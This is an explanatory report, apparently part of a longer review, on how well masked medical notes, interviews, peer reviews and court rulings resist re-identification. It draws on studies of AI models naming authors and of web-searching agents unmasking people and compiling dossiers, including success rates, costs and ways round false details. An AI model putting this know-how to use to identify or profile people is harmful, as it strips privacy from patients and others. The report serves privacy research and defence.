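In the LinkedIn test, everyone the program looked for had an account in the pool. A real adversary often can't be sure of that. Someone who searches a forum for Farrow doesn't know whether she has ever posted there, and if she hasn't, any account they pick will be the wrong one.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision:

Precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

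The four quantities are:

- π, the chance that the target is in the pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, which is the share of people in the pool whom the adversary identifies correctly. It is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, which is the share of people in the pool for whom the adversary picks somebody else.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, which is the share of people missing from the pool for whom the adversary picks anyone at all.

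Suppose an adversary with a TPR of 50%, an FMR of 5% and an FPIR of 5% tries to identify who wrote each of 10,000 texts, all by different people. The table compares a pool that certainly contains all of these people with one that contains 1% of them.

| | π = 100% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Targets in the pool | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct names | 5,000 | 50 |
| Wrong names, target in the pool | 500 | 5 |
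| Wrong names, target missing | 0 | 495 |
| Precision | 91% | 9% |

The adversary is equally skilled in both columns and finds half of the people who can be found. But in the second column, ten out of eleven names are wrong, and the adversary can't tell which. To get back to about 90% precision, they would have to name someone far less often. If that lowered recall to 20%, they would find 20 people and could give only about two wrong names, instead of 500.

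Knowing that someone is in a collection therefore helps an adversary a great deal, and this knowledge is what separates prosecutor risk from journalist risk. A colleague who knows that Holm Street released Farrow's note starts in the first column. A stranger who has a company's staff list and hopes that one of the patients works there starts in the second column or in a worse position.

Lermen and colleagues report that when any given target had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the pool, their methods still found at least 9% of the targets who were in it, at 90% precision. According to the formula, to reach that precision with a recall of 9%, the methods could give a name for no more than about one in a million of the targets who were not in the pool.

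The experiment included only about 5,000 missing people. A single wrong name among them would have been an error rate of 0.02%, far too high for 90% precision, so the 9% must come from a setting so strict that the program named none of them. That is a good result, but zero errors in 5,000 trials is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, which would reduce precision to around 1.5%. The experiment can't distinguish between that and 90% precision.

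People who are wrongly named can also be harmed. If an adversary publishes a list of supposed patients, a woman on it who never visited Holm Street may have trouble proving that. Low precision protects the real patients by hiding them among mistakes, but it shifts some of the harm to the people named by mistake.

### How much the person has written

Whether an adversary can name the target depends on both the size of the pool and how much information the adversary has about them. One of the Reddit tests shows how strongly that information can matter.

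Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 people who had discussed films in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The program had to match each person's comments in the large forum to their comments in the smaller ones, using the same pool of people each time. It could use only what they had said about films, including which films they mentioned, how much they seemed to like them and when they wrote.

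| Films mentioned in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

People were about 15 times as easy to find with ten or more shared films as with one. In the LinkedIn test, making the pool 89 times larger reduced recall by about a fifth. The two tests used different people and different clues, so their results can't be compared exactly, but the amount of material is clearly comparable to pool size in its effect on risk.

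Picking one person out of 9,781 takes 13.3 bits of information. Mentioning a film that everybody has seen supplies very few of those bits, while mentioning an obscure one may supply ten. Someone who discusses a dozen films is likely to include one or two that hardly anyone else mentions, and the combination of films adds more information.

The table probably exaggerates the effect of the films a little. People who mention ten of the same films in two places also tend to write more about each one, which gives the language model more opinions to compare. The researchers also left out everyone who never mentioned the same film in both places, and this method could not have found those people.

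A patient's whole file is much riskier for a hospital to release than a single note, even if each page is masked equally well. The clinician in Grouin's experiment succeeded only with sets of documents about the same patient. Holm Street could reduce this risk by releasing notes without showing which ones belong to the same patient, although that would make them useless for studying how an illness develops. It would also have to check that the contents of the notes don't reveal the connection, as two notes about an organist with a broken left wrist would.

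### Measuring against a whole population

Krčo and colleagues avoid choosing a list by calculating the risk against the whole US population. They took 100 profiles from census data and had GPT-4.1 write a text about each person, such as a conversation with a doctor. Each text contained five quasi-identifiers, such as occupation and marital status, and one invented direct identifier. Twelve masking tools then edited the texts, and a language model tried to infer the details the tools had removed.

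If the model recovered a direct identifier, Krčo and colleagues set the risk to 100%. Otherwise, they used a method from a 2019 paper by Rocher and colleagues to estimate the chance that someone who knew the correctly inferred quasi-identifiers would pick the right person out of the whole population. A risk above 20% counts as a successful re-identification.

This measure accounts for how rare each detail is. Living in Rhode Island, which has about 1 in 300 of the country's people, supplies around 8 bits, while living in California supplies around 3. The measure also avoids assuming that details are independent, because the census data shows which ones tend to occur together. Krčo and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who is a woman of 30. She is easier to single out than one who is a man of 50, because fewer women of that age have the job.

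The language model's success rate averaged 44% across the twelve tools when the texts stated the details in their usual form. It was 69% when the texts used slang or unusual spellings, mainly because several tools then missed direct identifiers. When the texts only hinted at the details, the rate was 28% with masking and 32% without it, so the tools hardly helped. Most of the protection came from the model's failure to understand the hints.

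Krčo and colleagues also tested texts with three, five and nine quasi-identifiers and no direct identifier. The success rate rose with each increase for all four tools in that test, reaching 60% for Presidio. Like the film test, this shows risk growing with the amount of information while the pool stays the same.

These percentages are for people who are easier to single out than most patients. Krčo and colleagues included a profile only if its five quasi-identifiers already gave a better than 90% chance of picking out the right person among all Americans, which makes the profiles useful for testing masking tools. The measure estimates whether a description would fit only one person. To name that person, an adversary would still need a source that lists people's names along with their race, education, occupation and marital status. No public list covers the whole country in this way.

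But the estimate may be far too low for an adversary with local knowledge. The largest-scale detail in these profiles is the state of residence. A description that fits 2,000 people in California counts as safe, but it may fit only one of the 400 people who stayed on a ward there.

### What takes the protection away

Farrow's masked note shows that she is a woman with a twin sister and lets the reader guess that she is an organist. Suppose, as before, that half the population is female and one person in 2,000 is an organist. Suppose also that one person in 60 has a twin sister. If these details are independent, the description fits one person in 240,000. How well that protects her depends on which group of people the adversary can search.

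| What else the adversary knows | People in the pool | Others expected to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Which country she lives in | 60 million | 250 |
| Which city and surrounding area | 600,000 | 2.5 |
| That she lives in Wexcombe | 2,500 | 0.01 |
| That she is one of the hospital's fracture patients from March 2024 | 400 | 0.002 |

A stranger who knows only the country would have to tell her apart from about 250 other women, and probably has no list of organists or twins to find any of them with. Knowing the town removes almost all of that protection, though the adversary would still have to ask somebody in Wexcombe or find a church website to get her name.

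In a German experiment that Evert describes, six people tried to identify those involved in ten court verdicts, with up to 35 minutes for each. The researchers had picked verdicts with many revealing details. The participants worked out one city from the average rents mentioned in a verdict, and an insurance company from the format of a reference number, but they named no individual correctly. Several of their answers were false leads, including a press report of a similar accident that had happened exactly a month earlier or later, and such coincidences are common when the pool of possible people is large.

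Fame makes a person easier to name, as a small pool of candidates does. In a test reported in *Textwash* (2022), people read masked descriptions and tried to name the person without a list. They identified about 18% of the very famous people and 2% of the semi-famous ones. A reader who suspects that a text is about a celebrity needs to consider perhaps a few thousand people, and already knows something about many of them. Few patients are nationally famous, but Farrow may be well known in her own town.

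Pool size gives her no protection from the churchgoer who saw her fall and doesn't need to search a pool at all.

To guard against everyone else, a data holder has to protect the details that define the pool as carefully as the details about the patient. Holm Street masked its own name, the date and the town in Farrow's note. If it then publishes the notes under the title "Holm Street fracture patients, March 2024", every reader has the information in the last row of the table.

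## How much background knowledge do AI models and web search now supply?

Charpentier and Lison's programs recovered few masked words without background documents, but they used small language models without internet access. Even without an archive, someone who gives Edda Farrow's masked note to a leading AI model of late 2026 can draw on what the model learned in training and, usually, on web search.

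### Recognising a writer from a single text

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested how well models can identify an author using only what they learned in training. They gave each model one text and asked who wrote it, without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. Their largest collection was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews by 3,342 researchers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models can't have memorised the answers. One member of the research team had co-chaired the conference's programme and could check the guesses.

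Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews. The rate was 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 (an earlier Anthropic model), 37.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 22.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It was 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

The conference had published a list of 3,672 reviewers without saying who reviewed what. When Fable 5.2 had to choose from this list, its accuracy at identifying who wrote each of 2,000 sampled reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. For reviews by people on the list, the model identified the reviewer about nine times in ten.

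The clues lie in both style and content. Fable 5.2 tended to mention technical reasoning or earlier research when explaining its correct answers, and more often mentioned the structure of the review when explaining its wrong ones. To test how well a model could identify authors from the topic alone, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on the same problem as each of 34 recent papers on language technology. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases when given five keywords and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author in 76%. Much of its success with specialist writing could therefore come from linking researchers to their topics, which disguising a writer's style would not prevent.

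The researchers also collected 1,258 Reddit comments that 860 users posted after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of the comments. This result is a linkage, because a username isn't a person's name, but it would lead an adversary to everything else the user has posted from the same account.

A model's stated confidence helps an adversary decide which answers to believe. Fable 5.2 reported confidence of 25% or higher for a quarter of its answers on the texts from public sources, and 87% of those answers were right.

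### People whom the models have hardly read

Every ICML reviewer was a researcher in a field that puts most of its papers online, which makes 55% a poor guide to the general public. Results varied enormously with how much a model was likely to have read by or about the writer:

| Writers | Exposure | Texts for which Fable 5.2 named the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | No activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
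| Reddit users | 1 to 50 posts and comments | 13% |
| Reddit users | More than 500 posts and comments | 69% |
| Fiction writers | No profile on Goodreads, a book-review site | 4% |
| Fiction writers | 1,000 to 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| ICML reviewers | Name unfamiliar to the model (0 out of 3) | 0% |
| ICML reviewers | Name very familiar to the model (3 out of 3) | 76% |

The last two rows use the model's own ratings of how familiar it is with a name. Desai and colleagues asked for these ratings because outside researchers can't inspect the models' training data. The ratings predicted successful identification better than the number of someone's posts did. Among Reddit accounts with similar numbers of posts, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the rest.

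Even within one profession, seniority affects how often a model recognises a writer. Six researchers contributed reviews they had written, none of which had ever been public under their names. Opus 5.5 recognised the two most senior contributors in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23%.

People who publish little therefore have considerable protection against this kind of recognition, but that protection is shrinking. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 44% of comments from accounts it rated as slightly familiar, up from 8% at the lowest setting. For unfamiliar accounts, the figure rose from zero to 8%. The slightly familiar group had only 19 accounts, so the exact gain is uncertain. But Fable 5.2 also named nearly twice as many Reddit users overall as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released less than two months earlier. People who have already published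 a great deal can't easily undo their exposure, because deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have learned from them.

At Holm Street Hospital, these results apply first to the doctor who wrote the note. A doctor with dozens of published papers might be recognisable, though a three-sentence note gives a model little evidence. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 14% of the short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Desai and colleagues did not test clinical notes. If a model named the doctor, an adversary could probably look up where the doctor works. That would reveal the hospital's name, which Holm Street had masked, and narrow the possible patients from those in a whole country to those in one hospital.

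Farrow wrote none of the note, so her writing style cannot identify her. But a model could have learned facts about her from what other people published, or could find them by searching.

### What agents find on the open web

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching the web, reading the results and deciding what to look for next. Researchers have tested agents on forum users and on people who gave interviews about their work. The success rates depend heavily on whom they chose to look for:

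| Test | People sought | Matches | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 338 | 226 (67%) | Had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles |
| Lermen and colleagues, scientists | 33 | 9 (27%) | Had discussed their past research |
| Li, scientists | 24 | 6 (25%) | Had mentioned a publication |
| *AgentDoxx*, simulated interviews | 822 | 47% to 48% (best models) | Had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves |
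| *AgentDoxx*, real interviews | 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) | Everyone in the collection |

The Hacker News users are the easiest targets in the table. As in their test with fixed pools, Lermen and colleagues first removed the direct identifiers but left in details such as employers and interests. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. These people had never tried to hide, and each had a public career history. Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52% of users, at a precision of 72% to 90%.

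The scientists came from a collection of 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic published in December 2025. The interviewer had asked each of the 125 scientists in the collection to describe a recent project. Li explains that a research project works well as a quasi-identifier because it combines technical vocabulary, an unusual problem and a specific contribution. If the project led to a paper, the same combination appears online next to the authors' names. Some of Li's matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has only one author.

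Both tests covered only the scientists who seemed most likely to have left such a record. Li's six matches are 5% of all 125 scientists, and the nine by Lermen and colleagues are 7%. Nobody could check the answers against a list of true identities. The agent used by Lermen and colleagues named 11 scientists. They rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile, and judged the other nine to be correct.

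To measure success against known answers, Li and Jianing Wen, both at Northeastern University, built *AgentDoxx*, which uses simulated interviews with 822 real people. These people had answered questions about themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to web pages about themselves. An AI model wrote each interview using details from the linked pages, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human readers did no better than chance at telling these interviews from real ones. The five best model configurations each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

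Those interviews resemble real ones, but the people in them are unusually easy to find because each had volunteered for public attention and the details in each interview came from a page that was still online. The agents could not use the original Reddit posts, but they could find the other pages. By contrast, most patients have no web page that describes what is in their medical notes.

The 3.4% for the real interviews is the only rate in the table for people who weren't selected for their public traces. Of the 1,250 interviews, 1,000 were with members of the general workforce. The true rate for today's best models is probably higher, because the direct identification attempts used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the researchers counted only matches they could verify. But they didn't have the true identities, so they can't rule out that a few of the 43 matches were wrong.

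### How memory and search work together

AI models can sometimes identify people without searching the web. In the simulated interviews, three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the people with web search switched off. One of them, Kimi K3, named nearly half with search. In 22% of all the interviews, it searched for the right name before any result had contained it. In another 19%, it did so only after the name had appeared in its results. Kimi K3 seems to have identified the people in the first group mainly from its training, since it still named 81% of them without search, compared with 25% of the second group. Taking a web page offline would therefore do little to protect the first group.

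For the rest, the difficulty is finding the right page. Even the most successful configuration retrieved a page containing the person's name for only 53% of the interviews. When the name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person 91% of the time, so better searching could raise the success rate considerably. Judging by these figures, an agent will usually fail when a person has no relevant page online and the model learned nothing about them in training.

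Search also makes the models give high-confidence answers more often. Without it, Kimi K3 gave far fewer of them, though more than 93% were still correct. An adversary can get reliable results from several of these models by keeping only the high-confidence answers. For the six strongest configurations with search, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

### The price of an investigation

Li spent less than half a dollar and about four minutes on each interview. Lermen and colleagues spent one to four dollars on each profile. These figures are per attempt, so the cost of a correct name depends on the success rate. At two dollars per attempt, an adversary would pay about $3 per correct name if 67% of attempts succeeded, as with the Hacker News users, and about $59 if only 3.4% did. Even $59 is low for someone with a strong motive, and a large organisation could afford to try to identify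 everyone in a collection.

An adversary may instead start with a name and want to know more about the person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on someone from sources that anyone can query online. The agent matched professional investigators on questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers, at an eighteenth of the cost. Other volunteers read dossiers about themselves, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. Some dossiers contained the volunteer's home address or evidence of affairs.

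According to a Chinese news report on the study, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), three investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators took about four hours per volunteer, cost an average of $284 and scored 55%. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for about $70. The investigators could also use AI, but they had to work entirely online, without interviewing neighbours or visiting anyone.

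Seven people are too few for a precise comparison. Volunteers may also be easier to investigate than other people, since people who carefully guard their privacy are less likely to agree to an investigation. According to 爱范儿, 97% of the volunteers who reviewed their dossiers found at least one mistake. In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook account for the volunteer's sister.

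A dossier can supply the facts for comparing candidates, though it doesn't identify the person in a masked text. The earlier calculation gave about 2.5 other women who would fit Farrow's description among the 600,000 people in her city and the surrounding area. 爱范儿 reports a cost of about $100 per dossier, so an adversary who had these women's names could investigate all of them for a few hundred dollars. Investigating 250 others across the country would cost about $25,000, and the adversary would first need a list of names.

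*Social-HUMINT* (2026) describes a system that built cheaper, less thorough profiles of 14 participants from their social media, for 14 to 18 cents each in model costs. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes a test in which people tried to identify individuals in anonymised Alphabet search records by combining the records with such profiles. The testers used AI models with web search to gather facts about potential targets from sources such as conference programmes and professional directories. These sources again have more information about people whose work puts them in public view.

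### Can AI rewriting keep an agent away?

AI models that can pick up clues masking software misses might also help to remove them. In a method Staab and colleagues proposed in 2025, one AI model plays the adversary and tries to infer personal details from the text, and its guesses guide repeated rounds of rewriting. Two related methods are IncogniText, which steers the adversary towards false answers, and RUPTA, which is designed to balance privacy against the text's usefulness.

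*AgentDoxx* points out that researchers had tested these methods only against models without web search, so nobody knows how well they resist an agent that can search. The earlier results may not carry over. A program that rewrites a text until a model can no longer infer the patient's age, town or income might leave in the patient's fall from the organ loft, which reveals none of the three. But an agent with a search engine could find that detail more useful for identifying the patient than anything else in the note.

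Wen and Li did test some simpler defences against agents. They used 143 simulated interviews in which at least one model had already named the person, so the starting rates are higher than in the full set of 822. The table shows the average for 12 model configurations, one of which had no web access, and the results for Kimi K3, one of the strongest:

| What the researchers did to the interviews | Average accuracy | Kimi K3 |
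|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masked names, places and similar terms with Presidio | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Used Presidio, then had an AI model paraphrase the text | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Removed passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replaced identifying details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Ordinary masking did little because the reviewers had already removed most of the obvious identifiers. After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one configuration could still name the person in 85% of them. The text still contained ordinary wording, such as a job description next to a project and a period of time. Paraphrasing helped, but it mostly preserved those facts, and Kimi K3 still named nearly two thirds of the people.

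Removing identifying passages worked better than Presidio. The researchers trained a small model to find these passages, using records of which details had led earlier agents to the right person. This is similar to the approach of Staab and colleagues, except that the adversary guiding the edits can search the web. Part of the improvement may come from deleting more text, since this method changed 2.6% of the characters and Presidio changed 0.4%. Kimi K3 still identified the right person more often than not.

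False details had about the same effect. They stopped every configuration from naming the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. In others, several models flagged facts that didn't fit, attributed them to transcript errors and still named the right person. 爱范儿 describes a similar result from the profiling study, in which one volunteer planted false facts online and the dossier included a note that this person seemed to be deliberately obscuring information. Hospitals could not use this method on notes they give to researchers, because it would falsify clinical facts such as which wrist was broken.

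Rewriting also protects writers unevenly. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. This reduced the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon in identifying authors from about 41% to about 15% for the peer reviews that the six researchers had contributed, but made little difference for scientific papers and short stories. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, the model recognised 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Desai and colleagues did not test the rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, their strongest model, or against agents with web search.

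The earlier rewrite of Farrow's note, which removed the organ loft and the twin sister, would probably also help against an agent, because the agent would have fewer facts to search for. But a researcher studying falls among church musicians would lose the same information.

### How much protection does obscurity still give?

Public facts can be so scattered that hardly anyone would bother to collect them, which gives people some protection. Privacy researchers call this "practical obscurity." Lermen and colleagues conclude that it no longer holds for people who post under pseudonyms, and Paleka and colleagues argue that AI agents are weakening it for everyone.

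For a few dollars, an AI agent can now carry out an investigation that once took a professional several hours, and an adversary can repeat it for thousands of people. But the successful tests mostly involved people who had published papers, posted often or linked to pages about themselves. The evidence is much weaker for people who have done none of these things. Fable 5.2 recognised none of the ICML reviewers who were unfamiliar to it, and the search through all 1,250 real interviews produced 43 matches. The 67% success rate on Hacker News therefore doesn't show that an agent could name two thirds of the patients in a hospital's masked notes.

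Farrow's risk depends on what is online about her. If a parish newsletter has reported her fall, an adversary no longer has to read thousands of church websites to find it. An agent can search them for a few dollars, so masking the town protects her much less than it once did. If the church's website only names her as its organist, the agent has a candidate but no evidence about the fall or the twin sister. It might find the sister on social media, or it might pick a different organist whose details fit. If there is nothing online about Farrow, the agent has no way to name her.

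She can't settle this by staying offline, since the newsletter's editor or her sister could publish the missing fact without knowing that the note exists. The hospital also can't settle it by running an agent on the note before releasing it, because the fact could be published later. In one of Li's interviews, a scientist described a project whose paper still seemed to be under review. Li couldn't find the paper, but found related work by many of the same authors and expected the scientist to be easier to identify once the paper appeared. Farrow's note could pass a search in March and fail one in June, after the church posts an appeal to repair the organ loft from which its organist fell.

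## Do the measured success rates hold for real private documents?

Researchers measured most of these success rates on Wikipedia biographies, published judgments and people who are easy to find online. The rates may not apply to Edda Farrow, because her hospital note is private and she isn't famous. In March 2026, Ochs and Habernal argued that published attacks on masked text overstate the risk. They said the attacking models had an unrealistic advantage because the test documents or the facts in them were already public, or the models had memorised them in training.

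### Tests that contain their own answers

In 2023, Patsakis and Lykousas gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, masked biographies of famous people and asked it whom they described. According to Ochs and Habernal, it identified 59% of the people when placeholders hid the details, and 50% when false details replaced the placeholders. The biographies were rewritten Wikipedia entries, and GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia.

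One of the masked biographies describes an actress and outspoken feminist best known for a film franchise. GPT-4 identified her as Emma Watson, and Ochs and Habernal got the same answer from a newer model with just a few keywords. They point out that the masked text fits Angelina Jolie equally well. If the same text had been about Jolie, the guess "Emma Watson" would have been wrong and the masking would have looked safer. The score therefore depends heavily on how famous the subject is.

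Lukas and colleagues (2023) trained their attacking model on the same documents it later attacked. They trained versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on emails from the energy company Enron, health reviews from Yelp and cases of the European Court of Human Rights. They then masked the documents with Presidio and had the model fill in the gaps. Ochs and Habernal report that it restored up to 15% of people's names in the emails and up to 18% in the court cases. Models trained on the masked versions restored none.

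That comparison shows that the names came from the model's training. An organisation that trains a model on its original files and then releases both the model and the masked files is in real danger of exposing names this way, but the result isn't evidence that a stranger could undo the masking.

In 2022, Morris and colleagues built a program that masked words in Wikipedia biographies until a second model could no longer identify the person described. In some cases that model still identified the person with 95% of the words masked, which would leave ten words of a 200-word biography. Ten words may be enough if they include a term as rare as "organ loft", and Morris and colleagues thought memorisation unlikely. However, the model had been trained on Wikipedia and then trained further on these biographies, so Ochs and Habernal suspect that it had memorised the sentences. Because either explanation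 fits, the result can't show how well an adversary who had never read the biography would do.

Ochs and Habernal raise the same objection to Charpentier and Lison's work, whose models were probably trained on the court judgments and Wikipedia articles. The objection is weaker here because a model that had memorised the judgments should have filled in many masked spans without any background documents, and GLM filled in under 1%.

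Ochs and Habernal have a stronger argument about the Polish government's agent, whose name GLM recovered from other cases. They say that treating a public official's name as private is a labelling mistake. There is some reason to mask the name, because it narrows down which case a text describes, but recovering it reveals nothing private about the applicant.

The models in the first three examples date from 2019 to 2023, so their success rates are now mostly of historical interest. Memorised answers have become harder to rule out since then, because outside researchers can't check what the leading commercial models were trained on.

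### Videos and court notices outside the training data

Ochs and Habernal also ran two small tests on texts that their model, gpt-oss-120b, was unlikely to have seen. The first used transcripts of 41 travel videos, each with fewer than 100 views, that people uploaded to YouTube in the two months after OpenAI released the model for public download on 5 August 2025. The second used English machine translations of 28 notices that Czech courts had put online in October 2018. The courts remove the links to such notices within 30 days, but these files had stayed on the servers, where the researchers found them by chance.

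The researchers masked the texts with Presidio and a second program, then gave the model one text at a time and asked for three guesses for each masked span. They counted a span as recovered if any guess matched the original exactly.

| Masked spans | Video transcripts | Czech notices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19.1% of 1,120 | 5.5% of 805 |
| Places | 19.4% of 747 | 11.9% of 294 |
| Organisations | 13.9% of 151 | 3.7% of 190 |
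| People's names | 15.5% of 110 | 0.8% of 243 |
| Most vulnerable single text | 51.5% | 36.4% |

The success rates for names overstate how well the attack worked. Most of the names the model recovered from the transcripts belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha and Monty Python. The model failed to recover the names of video makers who introduced themselves.

In the notices, the model recovered 0.8% of 243 spans, or about two, and both probably hid the same person's name. In one notice, a sentence in which a named person certifies a true copy appears three times. Presidio missed the name once, so the model could copy it into the other two places.

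Missed details helped with the videos too. In one transcript, the software left in "I Love NY gift shop" and a description of giant billboards. The model inferred from these that the family was in New York, which helped it make better guesses about the other places. Ochs and Habernal call their recovery rates alarming and blame them mainly on incomplete masking, so they recommend that a person check masked documents before release.

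Exact matching can also count a lucky guess as a successful recovery. When it had no clues, the model guessed common Czech names such as Jan Novák. Nobody in the notices had that name, but if someone had, the guess would have counted, even though such a common name does little to identify anyone.

These tests are a reasonable measure of what a model from mid-2025 could guess from masked text alone. The model could not search the web or consult other documents, and it had no private facts about the people. Ochs and Habernal also tried only to recover the masked spans, not to name anyone. Other adversaries might have found it easy to name the people in the videos. Someone who searched YouTube for a family's three-day trip to New York might have found the video, and a friend of the family could have recognised the trip without searching.

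The notices contain much less information that a model can use. The notice that Ochs and Habernal print is mostly standard wording about an uncollected letter and the court's opening hours. Once the name, birth date and address are removed, hardly anything in it is specific to the person. Farrow's note still describes an unusual accident after masking, so the low success rate for the notices is a poor predictor for hers.

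### When is public knowledge an unfair advantage?

Ochs and Habernal want to know whether the masking failed, while Farrow would want to know whether anyone can identify her, even if the last clue came from a newspaper rather than a gap in the masking. A real adversary's background knowledge includes news coverage, such as the television coverage that helped to identify Governor Weld.

Some public knowledge does make a test unrealistic. One check is whether the public source would still exist if the document under attack had stayed private. A newspaper would report a trial whether or not the court published its judgment. Li's matches between interviews and scientific papers also pass this check, because scientists publish papers regardless of who interviews them. Wikipedia biographies fail it, since the model has read the document itself or something very close to it. The news articles that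 Charpentier and Lison generated from their test judgments also fail, except as stand-ins for articles about cases that journalists really covered.

Success rates can be high even when a model can't have memorised the answers. The peer reviews that Desai and colleagues used had never been public, so no model could have learned who wrote them, but the best model still named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Those reviewers had published a lot of other work, so the test shows how well a recent model can use public traces of that kind, whereas gpt-oss-120b was more than a year older and had little information to work with.

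Ochs and Habernal think that AI models may well be able to infer details that masking has removed, and they don't claim that masking is safe. They criticize earlier experiments for failing to separate inference from memory.

### Fifty German court decisions

Published court decisions are useful for testing because the masked version is public while the court keeps the original. Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, gave 50 German decisions from 2016 to 2020 to 54 law students. Four or five students worked on each decision, each for up to 35 minutes. They could use anything on the internet that they could access for free, but had no inside information about the cases. They were used to reading court decisions but had little experience of re-identification.

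Deuber and colleagues confirmed that the students had together worked out 120 of the 484 masked items, or 25%. The researchers didn't have the originals, so they had to look for evidence that left only one possible answer. They could check 294 of the 379 answers that the students were fairly sure of, and 262 of those were right, a precision of 89%.

The masked items included cities, web addresses and reference numbers as well as names. In the next table, an item counts once for every student who had the chance to work on it.

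| Masked item | Chances | Attempts | Confirmed answers | Confirmed, as share of chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's names | 822 | 357 | 63 | 8% |
| Names of companies and other organisations | 464 | 242 | 47 | 10% |
| Cities | 276 | 155 | 53 | 19% |
| Courts and other authorities | 124 | 54 | 24 | 19% |
| All items, including other kinds | 2,244 | 1,047 | 262 | 12% |

People's names were harder to recover than cities, but students with half an hour each still succeeded 63 times, which is worrying for the courts. Not all of the names they recovered belonged to parties to a case. The category also covers lawyers, witnesses and experts, and Deuber and colleagues don't give separate figures for them. An expert witness with a professional website is presumably easier to find than a tenant who sued a landlord.

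The students often succeeded because the masking was weak. Many German courts shorten names to initials, and the students worked out 23% of the items shortened this way, compared with 6% of those replaced entirely with a neutral expression. German courts have nevertheless dismissed lawsuits over poor masking on the grounds that initials protect people well enough. The students worked out other items because the court had missed one occurrence of a word, or because a lower court had left the word unmasked in its own decision on the same dispute.

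The students found the rest of the information in public sources. News sites made up 23% of the sources they reported, and personal or company websites made up 21%. The researchers based more than half of their confirmations on details specific enough to leave only one candidate. Deuber and colleagues give the example of an athlete who came fifth at a named tournament in a given year.

The students did far better than the six people in Evert's experiment, who had the same time limit and named nobody in ten verdicts. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. Evert used verdicts from district courts, which handle everyday disputes, and notes that the sample of Deuber and colleagues leans strongly towards higher courts. Deuber and colleagues left out the federal courts, whose cases get the most press attention, but some of their 50 decisions involved prominent people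 or had received wide coverage.

Evert also reports a test on 17 published verdicts from more prominent cases, which earlier work had shown to be open to attack. After annotators masked the verdicts again, more thoroughly and with realistic false details, attacks succeeded on only a few, mostly because the press had already covered those cases.

Only about 2.3% of German court decisions from the past decade are available on free official websites. Most of the rest are presumably about ordinary people whose disputes no newspaper reported. The students would probably succeed less often with those decisions, especially if the courts stopped using initials.

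### Swiss rulings and the newspapers

In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) had language models guess the names in 7,673 masked rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2019. The models had no background documents, though some had trained on Swiss news articles and court rulings. The models identified one person. The court, which knows the people in its rulings, had agreed to check guesses, but only to a limited extent.

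That is close to the test that Ochs and Habernal ask for, because the documents were real and the court held the answers. But the models were weak by current standards, and the two that succeeded had only 561 million parameters. Nyffenegger and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most believable guesses. It kept answering that the person's name wasn't in the text, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy. Those refusals don't show whether it could have named the person.

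The second experiment gave the models much more knowledge. With a law student's help, the researchers had identified the people in seven rulings by hand, matching clues such as a case number or prison sentence to press reports. They collected about 100 newspaper articles on each case and mixed in 1,000 unrelated ones. A search program picked the five most relevant passages for each ruling, and GPT-4 received them with a summary of the ruling. It gave at least part of the right name for five of the seven people and the full name for one. An older model, GPT-3.5, managed four. Without the articles, no model named any of the seven.

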